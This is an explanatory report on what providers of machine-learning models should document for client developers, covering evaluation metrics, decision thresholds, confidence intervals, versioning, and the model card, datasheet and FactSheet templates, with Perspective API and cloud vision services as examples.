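# What AI model documentation should tell client developers about evaluation, metrics and limits

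## What is there to know about a model besides how to use it?

AI model documentation is the written material that comes with a machine-learning model when one party trains the model and another builds on it. The provider trains and releases the model, either by running it as an online service or by publishing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, for anyone to download. The client developer, called a "downstream developer" in some studies and laws, builds an application on the model. Client developers seldom meet the provider. They work through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests a program can send to the service and the replies it gets back, and otherwise depend on what the provider has chosen to write down.

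Suppose a developer who looks after a news site's comment section wants help with abuse, so she signs up for a provider's toxicity classifier. The model takes a comment and returns a score between 0 and 1, higher for comments that readers are more likely to find abusive. Her code hides every comment that scores above 0.8. This provider is imaginary, but it closely resembles Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. At its peak, Perspective API processed 500 million requests a day, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

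### Three layers of documentation

What a provider can tell this developer falls into three layers: usage instructions, facts about the model, and metaknowledge.

Usage instructions cover how to call or run the model, including its inputs, outputs, parameters and prices. The provider might write: "Send the comment as plain text and read the toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1, from the reply." Google's *Get started with Perspective API* is a tutorial of this type. It walks through a sample request, shows which field of the reply holds the score, and ends once a comment has come back with a score of 0.9 out of 1.0. A developer can finish it without asking what the 0.9 measures.

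Facts about the model describe what it is and what it does. For example, a provider might write, "The classifier is a neural network trained on English comments from news sites, and it is 93.5% accurate." Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives facts of this kind about Perspective. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists the other attributes the models can score, such as insult, profanity and threat.

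Metaknowledge usually means knowledge about knowledge. Writers on documentation have no settled term for knowledge about a provider's claims for a model, so this report calls it metaknowledge. It covers how the provider established a claim, under what conditions the claim holds, and why the provider measured it that way. For example, a provider might write, "The 93.5% comes from 1,000 news-site comments that we labelled by hand and scored at a threshold of 0.8. We chose that threshold because publishers told us they mind losing a harmless comment more than missing a toxic one. We have not tested the model on chat messages."

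The line between facts and metaknowledge is not always sharp. A description of the training data is a plain fact until the developer uses it to judge whether the 93.5% applies to her site. Roughly, a sentence is metaknowledge if it changes how she should interpret another sentence. Perspective provides two examples. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to the people who labelled the training data required only one of the two, so the definition alone gives the wrong idea of what the model learned. Jigsaw's technical documentation also explains that the scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, unlike any ordinary comment section. A developer who has only the usage instructions could easily but wrongly assume that a score of 0.9 means that nine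 readers in ten would object, or that the comment is nearly as bad as a comment can be, even though the instructions themselves are correct.

### Why a contract is not enough

Programmers have managed for decades with little besides usage instructions. This works tolerably well for most software components because a conventional interface can come with a contract, which states what the caller must supply and what the component will then do. *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) gives the example of a Java method that extracts part of a text and requires the start position to be no greater than the end position. If the caller meets that condition, the method always returns the characters between the two positions. The paper extends the idea to machine-learning libraries, where a contract might require a program to train a model before using it to make predictions. Such a contract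 governs the order of the calls but cannot guarantee that a prediction will be right.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use tax software to explain how machine-learned models differ from conventional software. A computed tax return is either correct or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that got it right for only 98% of taxpayers. One wrong result for one valid input is a bug. No comparable rule determines whether a text is toxic. The three write that developers turn to machine learning because they have no specification. Developers collect examples, have people label them, and let the training process find patterns that reproduce the labels. The resulting behaviour is "learned rather than directly specified by developers", according to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting such systems. The labellers may also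 disagree with one another.

When the classifier gives a harmless joke a score of 0.85, the provider has not broken a promise, because everyone expected some errors. The provider can instead report how often the model erred on a sample of comments, though a different sample would give a different rate. In *Deploying a Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), Christian Kästner compares a model's target distribution, the kind of input it is meant to handle, to the precondition in a contract. He adds that providers often find this distribution hard to describe. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that reads text in images should handle slanted lettering or emojis, and write that down, because the interface will accept the image either way.

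Kästner and colleagues concede that even for conventional software, most specifications are informal and partial, if anyone has written them at all. But engineers can still write a specification when they need one and use it to settle whose component is at fault. They mostly can't do this for a learned model, so developers have to rely more on the description of how it was tested.

Developers can't tell this from the interface, because a request to a classifier looks like a request to a weather service. *Requirements of API Documentation* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2020) examines cloud services that label images. It notes, from questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, that many developers do not think of these services in the probabilistic way their designers do. It also draws on 21 earlier works to set out five requirements for good API documentation of any kind. These include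 descriptions of usage and design rationale, meaning the reasons behind the interface. The demand for design rationale is thus older than the AI services, as is the failure to meet it. An earlier study by Maalej and Robillard, summarised in the paper, found that the reference documentation of Java and .NET covered functionality well but concepts and rationale much less.

### How a test becomes a number

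Breaking down the 93.5% shows what the metaknowledge sentence adds. The 1,000 labelled comments are the test set, which the provider kept out of training and uses to check the model. Suppose that people judged 100 of them toxic and 900 harmless. The provider runs the classifier on all of them and flags any that score above 0.8. Each comment then falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix, depending on how people labelled it and whether the classifier flagged it.

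| | Flagged (above 0.8) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |

A metric is a rule that turns these counts into a single number, and several rules are in common use:

- Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model got right: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flagged: 45 / 900, or 5%.
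- The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it missed: 20 / 100, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of toxic comments that it caught: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really were toxic: 80 / (80 + 45), or 64%.

Precision measures, in the words of Dalhousie University's course notes *Evaluation metrics for regression & classification*, "If we flag something, how often are we right?" For the developer of the comment site, precision is about two in three, which sounds much worse than the 93.5% accuracy from the same test. Accuracy looks high here mainly because most comments are harmless, so even a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Which number she should care about depends on which mistake is worse for her. With spam filters, the course notes *Measuring and Validating Classification Model Quality* point out, people usually consider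 losing a genuine email worse than getting a piece of junk in the inbox.

The figures also depend on the decision threshold, the score above which an application acts. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 lets the same classifier catch 90 of the 100 toxic comments, but also makes it flag 90 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false positive rate doubles to 10% and precision falls to 50%. Often the client developer, or whoever wrote the software she installed, sets the threshold. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the documentation of an add-on that connected a commenting platform to Perspective, sets a default of 0.8 and states that the software will reject any comment above it. But *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes sample documentation for Perspective's classifier that rules out fully automated moderation. A plugin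 user who read only the configuration page would have had no reason to suspect a conflict.

The base rate is the share of incoming cases that belong to the class the model is meant to detect. In the test set it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. On a gardening forum it might be 1%, and precision would be far lower there even if the model flagged the same share of comments in each class.

Finally, a test result depends partly on which examples happened to be in the sample. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For 80 caught out of 100, Wilson's standard formula gives a range of roughly 71% to 87%. For 800 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 77% to 82%. For 8 out of 10, it widens to 49% to 94%, which gives almost no information. Mitchell and colleagues consider these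 intervals especially important when a provider reports results separately for groups of people or types of input, because each group or type has fewer examples.

A confidence interval covers only the random variation that comes from sampling. It doesn't account for differences between the test data and the client's data, such as when the provider drew its comments from news readers but the client's users are teenagers on a gaming site. To judge those differences, the developer needs a description of the test set. The results in the Perspective card, for example, come from artificial sentences made by inserting words for identities into templates. In real data certain groups attract a disproportionate share of the abuse, so artificial sentences make it easier to check whether merely mentioning a group affects the model's output. But Mitchell and colleagues caution that the set covers only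 a small range of very specific comments. Without this explanation, a developer would have no way to know that the results don't predict how the model will perform on her own comment section.

### From component datasheets to system cards

Engineers who buy hardware have long dealt with a version of this problem. All capacitors behave alike on a circuit diagram, but real ones deviate from the ideal in different ways, and a deviation that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. Every electronic component therefore comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the datasets developers use to train and test models.

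Two related proposals followed within the year. In August 2018, *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, proposed documentation modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance, usually based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. The paper focused on finished AI services and the gap in expertise between the data scientists who mostly build them and the ordinary software developers who mostly use them. Mitchell and colleagues posted their paper on model cards in October and presented it at a conference in January 2019. A model card is a one- to two-page record of a model's intended use, evaluation, metrics and limits. Providers of today's large models also publish system cards, which report on the evaluations and safeguards of a released model or product and are often far longer. This is partly because a large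 language model is used for many different tasks, which no single test set can represent, while an earlier subject such as a toxicity classifier has only one.

Model documentation borrowed the datasheet from electronics without the standard tests behind it. The figures on a capacitor's datasheet mean the same from one manufacturer to the next because international standards, developed by the International Electrotechnical Commission, fix the tests. Machine learning had no standard stress tests in 2018, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged. Without a standard test, a buyer can learn little from a result unless the documentation also describes how the test was done. Arnold and colleagues wanted to go further and stop suppliers from choosing the metrics and test conditions, since a supplier may pick the ones that flatter its product.

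The more modest claim is that providers should explain to client developers how they evaluated a model and why they chose their metrics, along with how to use it. This is debatable. Writing these explanations takes the provider time and may expose weaknesses. A developer with a few hundred labelled comments could test the classifier herself instead of relying on the provider's account, and many developers may never open a document they don't need to get their code running.

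## What goes wrong when developers get only usage instructions?

Most of the evidence is about one kind of product, cloud services that label images. A developer sends the service a photograph and gets back labels such as "dog" or "food", each with a confidence score. From 2019 to 2021, a group at Deakin University in Australia, led by Alex Cummaudo, studied what developers wanted to know about these services, what confused them, and whether the services changed over time. This work is old by AI standards, but later studies, which cover newer models, include less about documentation.

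### What developers wanted and what vendors supplied

Cummaudo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier studies of API documentation and drew from them a checklist of 34 items, ranging from code snippets to licensing terms. Seven fall under design rationale: the purpose of the API, what people can build with it, which developers it suits, who will use the finished applications, success stories, comparisons with similar APIs, and limitations. Most of these seven help a developer decide whether to choose the service, but none covers how the vendor tested it or why the vendor picked a metric.

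The group then asked 104 developers how much they agreed with a statement about each item. Limitations, the purpose of the API and success stories were all in the highest of five bands. The six lowest items included descriptions of who should use the API and explanations of how it relates to the theory behind it. Developers apparently want to know what a service can't do more than they want to read about the theory.

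The survey is weak evidence, though. Few people would disagree that knowing an API's limitations is important. None of the 34 items scored in the bottom two bands, and even a printed guide scored well. Of the 104 respondents, 22 came from the researchers' own group and 44 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. No statement mentioned test methods or metrics, so the survey can't show that developers want reasons for metrics in particular.

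In March 2019 Cummaudo also reviewed the documentation of Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Azure Computer Vision. All three vendors supplied code snippets, tutorials and success stories. Amazon had the most detailed page on limitations, which listed the maximum number of faces or words the service could detect in an image and the permitted image sizes and file types. Google and Microsoft mostly scattered such limits through their reference pages.

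These limits define which requests the service will process, but a request can meet all of them and still get a wrong answer. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme case in which they sent one of the three services an image of a single white pixel. It returned labels including "microwave oven" and "sky", with confidence scores between 51% and 95%. Even the group's advice to vendors on this item covered only input requirements and the types of label a service can return, and did not ask for error rates.

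Maalej and Robillard (2013), in *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, measured how often reference pages for ordinary software give reasons. Their 17 trained coders read 5,574 randomly chosen entries for Java and .NET, two large programming platforms. Two coders read each entry and marked which of 12 types of knowledge it contained. One type, "purpose and rationale", answered "why" questions, such as why an element exists or why it was designed a certain way. The table gives the share of entries that contained each of four types. Members are the individual methods and fields inside a class or interface.

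| Type of knowledge | Java classes and interfaces | Java members | .NET classes and interfaces | .NET members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 63.8% | 64.0% | 73.9% | 67.6% |
| Purpose and rationale | 21.2% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| Quality (such as speed) and internal workings | 6.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Uninformative boilerplate | 13.6% | 43.3% | 23.5% | 51.0% |

The coders disagreed about purpose and rationale in roughly a quarter of entries, usually because one of them had seen a reason that wasn't there. Maalej and Robillard corrected for this, and even if the exact figures are off, reasons were clearly much rarer than descriptions of function.

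### Scores that developers could not interpret

Developers who get stuck often ask for help on Stack Overflow. For *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (2020), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues collected 1,425 Stack Overflow questions that mentioned image services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM.

Some of these problems are what one would expect when developers have only usage instructions. One developer had found the score in the reply but wrote that it was "not so clear to me what 'score' actually means". Another wanted an app to act whenever the service detected a banana with enough confidence, and asked how to "define and validate the threshold value". A third was getting boxes around printed characters that were accurate in one part of an image and wrong in another, and could not tell whether that was normal for a probabilistic system, a bug in the service, or a mistake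 in reading the reply. A description of the reply's format doesn't answer that question, but a published error rate for small characters would have helped.

Such questions were a minority. The largest group, 32%, concerned error messages, and 22% asked how to do something with the API. In another 16%, the service didn't behave as the developer expected, and 11% showed confusion about the underlying concepts. Much of the trouble therefore came from the usage instructions themselves, or from developers not reading them. The paper also reports that 48% of posts asked for more complete documentation, but this seems to mean 48% of the roughly one in ten posts that raters classed as being about documentation alone, or about 5% of the total. All these percentages are rough, because agreement between the raters was only slight on one of their two classification schemes and fair on the other.

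The researchers think many developers didn't complain about missing background because they didn't know documentation should contain it. This is plausible but hard to prove from forum posts. A developer who misreads a score without noticing has no reason to post a question, so the problem could be bigger than it appears from the posts.

Better documents wouldn't solve everything either. Cummaudo and colleagues rated a sample of 50 posts on two scales that teachers use to describe levels of understanding. About a third of the ratings on one scale, and about an eighth on the other, were at levels where they thought the developer needed teaching rather than a better manual.

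### Developers working with newer models

More recent work suggests that developers still have this complaint, despite the change in technology. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on models that others have trained, and analysed 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed 86 more practitioners. Four of the 16 interviewees said poor documentation made it harder to prevent failures. In the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest agreement score among 11 challenges, at 4.26 out of 5. But the lowest score was 3.72, so respondents agreed with nearly every challenge listed, much as in the earlier survey.

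The interviewees' actions are more informative than the statements they agreed with. Fourteen of the 16 tested their models for failures, but only five described reading about a model's ethics or robustness, for instance in research papers, and three described examining the contents of datasets. Eight relied on the companies behind the models to prevent failures. Yet in the survey, 96% called it very or extremely important to check the data used to train the original model. A client of a hosted model can seldom check this unless the provider publishes the data or describes it well. So at least some developers were relying on providers for things they considered important but couldn't inspect.

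Gao and colleagues also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Half involved unreliable models, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's output. Survey respondents had rated unintended use the least important of eight concerns. A statement of a model's limits is supposed to prevent such use, but the incident data don't show how often that statement was missing or whether anyone would have acted on it. There is fairly good evidence that poor documentation confuses developers, but the evidence that it harms the public is mostly indirect.

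Many developers who use large language models now write an embedded prompt, a piece of text inside a program that tells the model what to do, and revise it until the output looks right. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers, watched eight of them at work and surveyed 50. The researchers identified 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt. They then examined 72 tools and found that 16 of the 50 needs, including four of the most important, had no support. Even where a tool existed, most developers found the answer by hand.

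The study shows that client developers do a lot of their own investigation with little help. It assessed software tools, so it does not show that providers' documents failed to meet the same 16 needs. Liang and colleagues expect some of the needs to persist however good the models become, because someone will still have to decide what the software should do and whether the output matches.

### Outputs that changed without notice

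A developer who has worked out how a model behaves may have to start again if the provider changes the model. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same photographs to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. Their two larger collections held 1,650 personal photographs and 5,000 images from a public dataset, and they repeated the requests about every eight days. One service, which the paper does not identify, changed its top label for 16% of the personal photographs and 6% of the public images. Two services also suddenly changed the capitalisation of their labels, and a program that looks for "dog" may not recognise "Dog".

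The address for client requests stayed the same throughout, and the vendors did not tell clients about the changes. When Cummaudo checked, Amazon had not updated its release notes since 2017. Google and Microsoft updated theirs more often but still did not fully describe how the output was changing.

The researchers compared only the wording of labels, so a switch from "car" to "automobile" would count as a change. They did not measure whether the new labels were better. Even an improvement can break an application whose rules depend on the old labels. Moving to another vendor is not an easy fix, because all three services gave the same top label, by exact wording, for fewer than 5% of the images in each collection.

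The group studied only image services and said it did not know whether language services would show the same pattern. But there are reasons to expect trouble with hosted language models. Developers tune a prompt by trial and error against the current version of a model, and wording that suits one version may not suit the next. A change of version is also harder to detect, since a language model can give different answers to the same input even when the model has not changed.

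Suppose an assistant follows a formatting rule in 95% of runs. After a suspected update, the developer tries it 20 times and sees three failures. That 15% failure rate is triple the earlier 5%, but an unchanged model would produce three or more failures in 20 runs about one time in 13. She would need many more runs to be sure the model had changed, whereas with a dated notice from the provider she would know straight away.

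Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that vendors let a client request the model as it was on a particular date, such as the day the client finished testing. They also wanted each reply to include an identifier that the client could use to look up the model's version and training date. A client can request an old version only while the provider keeps it running. Perspective's clients will lose the service at the end of 2026 and will have to replace it, whichever version they tested.

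### Can developers simply run their own tests?

If providers explain so little, a developer could ignore their claims and test the model on her own data. This is sound but limited advice, and most of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed already did it.

The developer with the comment section uses a classifier whose provider reported a false positive rate of 5%. She runs it on 300 harmless comments picked at random from her own site, and it hides none of them. If the true rate on her site were 5%, the chance of that would be 0.95^300, or about one in five million. She has learned that the false positive rate is far lower on her site than on the provider's test set, which the provider could not have told her.

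Her 300 clean results still allow a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The usual convention is to rule out only rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. On a site with 10,000 harmless comments a day, a 1% failure rate could mean 100 of them are wrongly hidden.

The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none fail. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would need to test about 3,000 harmless comments without a failure. If one of the original 300 had failed, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%.

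The limit is also much looser for smaller groups within the sample. If 15 of the 300 comments were in a regional dialect and the classifier hid none of them, the true rate for that dialect could still be as high as 18%.

Missed abuse is harder to measure, because the developer first has to find it. On a gardening forum where 1% of comments are toxic, she would have to read about 30,000 comments to collect 300 toxic ones. At ten seconds each, that takes 83 hours. Reading only the comments that the classifier scores highly would be faster, but she would never see the toxic ones it misses. A provider that serves many sites can collect a large set of toxic comments once, so that each client doesn't have to repeat the search.

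Private testing is best for questions about the client's own situation because it uses her comments, her threshold and her idea of which mistakes are worst. It also covers the whole application, including any errors in her own code, and lets her check whether the provider has exaggerated. If she saves the test set and reruns it every week, she may notice an unannounced change. All this assumes that the sample resembles future traffic, and three hundred comments from a quiet week in spring may not represent the week of an election.

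Some facts are out of reach however many tests she runs, because they concern what the provider did or plans to do:

- **What the training labels meant.** She can see that the model gives a joke a high score, but not what instructions the labellers had when they judged similar jokes.
- **Whether the model has already seen the test.** If she saves effort by using a public dataset, the provider may have trained on it, and the result will look better than it should.
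- **Which results the provider left out.** A provider may have tried several metrics or test sets and published the most flattering. Her own results can make her suspicious but can't tell her what is missing.
- **What other clients have reported.** A failure that is too rare to appear in her 300 comments may be familiar to a provider that handles millions.
- **When the model will change.** A repeated test can reveal a change only after it has happened.

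This information would make her own tests more useful, though providers have reasons for withholding some of it and developers might not use it. If the provider warned her that the classifier often misjudges the regional dialect, she could collect 300 harmless comments in that dialect instead of 15. If the classifier hid many of them, she would discover the problem before her readers did. If it hid none, the upper limit on its error rate for harmless comments in the dialect would fall from 18% to 1%.

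## What do model cards, datasheets and FactSheets ask providers to explain?

Three templates from 2018, the model card, the datasheet and the FactSheet, ask providers for much of the information that developers can't get from their own tests. They ask for facts, such as which dataset the provider used for testing, and for the reasons behind the provider's choices. The reasons are easier to leave out, because a document can look complete without them.

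### The model card, section by section

The template by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections.

| Section | Facts requested | Reasons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | None |
| Intended Use | Intended uses and users, and uses the provider rules out | Why the provider created the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of these the results cover | Why the results cover these factors and not the others |
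| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, method for estimating uncertainty | Why these measures over others, and why these thresholds |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets and any processing before the test | Why these datasets |
| Training Data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups if the rest is secret | Why these datasets, if the provider can disclose it |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations, such as older men | None |
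| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | None |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed, features of an ideal test dataset | None |

Mitchell and colleagues ask providers for reasons mostly in the three model card sections that describe the test: Factors, Metrics and Evaluation Data. They use the example of a surveillance camera to show why the reasons are needed. The people who run the camera may care most about a low false negative rate, so that it misses nobody, while the people it watches may care most about a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that providers list all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized during development and why. They also suggest that cards on a web page include a slider that shows how the results change with the decision threshold.

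Shorter versions of the template tend to leave out the request for reasons. The paper's one-page summary turns the questions into labels such as "Decision thresholds", and in the three test sections only the label "Motivation", under Evaluation Data, suggests that the provider should justify anything. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a guide from a popular site for sharing models, asks, "What metrics will be used for evaluation?" but not why the provider chose them. It does advise providers to choose metrics that are meaningful for foreseeable uses, though it says most of them use the section to report average benchmark scores. The site's *Building a model card* guide tells providers to name the metric and the dataset so that readers can compare models. A provider could follow both guides without explaining any of its choices.

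### Reading the smile-detector card

Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. A developer building an app that picks the smiling photos out of a family album would find this listed as an intended use, along with how the researchers tested the model and why they chose those tests.

The card reports four error rates, each with a 95% confidence interval. Two are the false positive and false negative rates. The others are the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate, the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong. The researchers chose these four because together they cover the different errors a yes-or-no classifier can make, and because several definitions of fairness require one or another of them to be equal across groups. The card therefore includes the false discovery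 rate, which the developer needs to estimate how many of the app's picks would be wrong. But the researchers don't state in the card which error they tried hardest to avoid, although their own paper recommends doing so.

The card reports all its rates at a threshold of 0.5, where every type of error falls between 0.04 and 0.14. That threshold is convenient for reporting results because no error rate is far above the others, but it is a poor guide to setting a threshold for an app. A family has plenty of photos, so this developer can skip the doubtful ones and would probably set the threshold higher. An app that describes photos to blind people, another intended use, has to describe every face, and wrongly calling someone unsmiling is as much a mistake as the reverse. The card has no results for 0.7 or 0.9, so neither developer can see how the error rates would change at a different threshold.

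The test photos come from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrities' faces, which was "chosen as a basic proof-of-concept." That barely justifies the choice, but it is a useful warning to developers that nobody picked the photos to resemble any real use. The card describes the model as particularly intended for younger audiences, yet the test sorted celebrities only into "young" and "old", so the result for young celebrities is little help to someone whose photos are mostly of toddlers.

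The card explains the factors better. It lists race, skin type, camera and lighting among the things that might affect the model, but reports results only for gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest. It also cites other research that found disproportionate errors related to skin type. The developer therefore knows to collect some photos and test the effect of skin type herself, when she might otherwise assume that the researchers had checked it and found nothing worth reporting.

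The card rules out using the model to detect emotions, because people labelled the photos by physical appearance, not by what anyone felt. This is perhaps the most useful reason on the card, although it is not given in answer to a "why" question. A developer can apply it to products the researchers never thought of, such as one that estimates customers' satisfaction from their faces.

The results also matter for the album app. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so more of the app's picks of a grandfather would be wrong. The card is a prototype from a research paper, so some thin answers are forgivable. But each of its good reasons gives the developer something to test or avoid, while the reason for the threshold mostly explains how the researchers laid out their results.

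### Datasheets and the data behind the score

A model card names the test dataset but leaves most of the detail to other documents. Mitchell and colleagues expect the dataset's own documentation to cover who labelled the examples, what instructions and pay they received, and how often they agreed. The datasheet, the template by Gebru and colleagues, is designed for this. Its roughly 50 questions follow the life of a dataset:

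- Motivation: for what purpose did someone create the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Composition: what does it contain, is it a representative sample of something larger and, if not, why not?
- Collection: how, when and from whom did the creators get the data, and did those people consent?
- Preprocessing and labelling: what did the creators remove, change or label?
- Uses: which tasks has it served, and for which is it unsuitable?
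- Distribution and maintenance: who may use it, who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions?

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions for about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats their list as the existing standard and adds only a few questions about security.

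A client developer needs a datasheet for the test data at least as much as for the training data, because the score describes the model's performance only on the test data. Suppose the provider of the toxicity classifier that was 93.5% accurate on 1,000 comments began with 1,200 and dropped 200 because the people labelling them disagreed. If the classifier matches the majority view on only 60% of those 200, its accuracy on the full set is (935 + 120) / 1,200, or 87.9%. The published figure is correct for the comments the provider kept, but the developer's site will also receive disputed ones. The datasheet's question about removing examples would reveal that the provider had dropped them. A model card has a similar prompt about filtering, but much less room for the answer.

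Gebru and colleagues give an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007 to test whether software can tell if two photos show the same person. About 78% of the people in it are male and 84% are White. Fewer than 2% are under about 20, so a model could do badly on all of them and its average score would barely change. The creators found the faces with an existing face-detection program, so the dataset leaves out any face the program missed, perhaps because of poor light or an awkward angle. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model works well on such faces.

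A datasheet is hard to write long after the dataset was created. Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it so well, yet several answers are "Unknown", including whether anyone notified the people in the photographs or carried out an ethical review. A datasheet also doesn't prove that a dataset contains what its creators claim, or that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), though a careful reader may find signs that the test doesn't.

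### FactSheets and the reader they serve

Of the three templates, the FactSheet by Arnold and colleagues has the most direct questions about testing. It asks which datasets the provider used, whether an outsider could use them to repeat the test, and how the provider divided the data between training and testing. It also asks which metrics the provider used, with the instruction "Please briefly justify the choice of metrics." The provider then reports the results, including speed and availability, and explains whether anyone else has tested the service and how a third party could check the figures. Later questions cover unsuitable applications and the performance to expect on data unlike the provider's own.

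A sample FactSheet in the paper describes an imaginary fingerprint service, whose client makes electronic locks for call centres. Its equal error rate is 3.7%, which means that at one setting it accepts 3.7% of non-matching prints and rejects 3.7% of genuine ones. It rejects 6.0% of genuine prints if it is set to accept at most 1% of non-matching ones, and 12.4% if it is set to accept none of the non-matching prints in the test. In a call centre where 500 people scan a finger each morning, those last two settings would wrongly reject about 30 or 62 of them, which the lock maker can weigh against the risk of letting in a stranger.

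The company justifies these metrics only by saying that a fingerprint competition in 2002 used them, so the numbers are more useful than the reason for choosing them. Providers often give this kind of justification when a field has already worked out which errors matter, and following the usual practice may then be a good enough reason. It is a much weaker reason when the usual practice developed for a different use.

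In another test, the company looked for bias by trying the service on its own staff and other office workers in the building, and found no systematic difference between groups. Elsewhere in the document, it warns that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labour. A test on office workers was unlikely to reveal that problem. A developer who had read only "no bias found" might have installed the locks on a building site.

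The format also lets providers avoid answering questions. "Proprietary" is a valid answer, and it is the only one the imaginary company gives when asked how it monitors changes in performance over time. But Arnold and colleagues want providers to be able to add test results to a published FactSheet and never remove them. This would stop a provider from withdrawing a bad result after publishing it, but the provider could still choose not to publish it.

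IBM's researchers later moved away from a single long questionnaire. After documenting nearly two dozen models, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* that "one size does not fit all". A person who checks models before release needs details of data cleaning and bias, while a business owner wants to know whether the model is meeting the company's needs. In their method, a team first interviews the people who will read the document and those who will write it. The team drafts a template, tries to fill it in, has the real writers complete it, and asks readers what is missing, superfluous or confusing. It then makes further templates for other readers. This advice comes from the researchers' own experience, and the paper doesn't compare the results with those of a standard form.

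One of the templates by Richards and colleagues is for developers choosing a model from an online catalogue. Its ten questions include what the metrics are, what the test set was, and where the model does well or badly. The researchers dropped the question of why the provider chose the metrics, and they don't explain why.

The FactSheet they made with this template, for a model that finds objects in photographs, explains the choice of metric even though the template has no question about it. Under the heading "Why mAP for Object Detection?", it says that mean average precision covers both whether the model names an object correctly and whether it locates it correctly. Plain accuracy could mislead, because some objects, such as cats, may be far more common in the test photos than others. But the FactSheet gives no reason for its default threshold of 0.7 and describes the test data in a single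 sentence. The writers evidently expected developers to wonder about the unfamiliar metric, and they may have been right. But an unexplained threshold can do more harm, because it looks familiar and developers are less likely to question it.

### Comparable or tailored?

The three templates overlap, but none of them replaces the others.

| | Model card | Datasheet | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object described | A trained model | A dataset | A finished AI service |
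| Main readers | Developers, policymakers, people the model affects | People who create or use the dataset | Developers who use the service; later, a separate template for each kind of reader |
| Evaluation procedure | Test data, processing, uncertainty, results by group | How the creators collected, labelled and divided the data | Test data, method, results, outside tests |
| Reasons for metrics | Yes, and for thresholds | No, since it describes no model | A brief justification; absent from the ten-question version |
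| Limits | Ruled-out uses, untested groups | Unsuitable tasks, gaps and errors in the data | Unsuitable applications, performance on different data |

People who had worked on all three formats helped write *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024), which proposes four principles instead of another template. Documentation should be comparable, with a consistent format across models; legible to its intended readers; actionable, with enough detail for those readers to make decisions; and robust, which mainly means kept up to date. Models can change a great deal, which is why Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for Perspective gives separate results for two versions of the classifier.

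These principles can conflict, as Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed form makes comparison easy but includes questions that are irrelevant to some products and omits others that matter. Their example is the Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary modelled on food labels, which has some entries that aren't relevant to every kind of data. FactSheets, by contrast, let each provider write its own questions, so a developer may be unable to compare two documents question by question.

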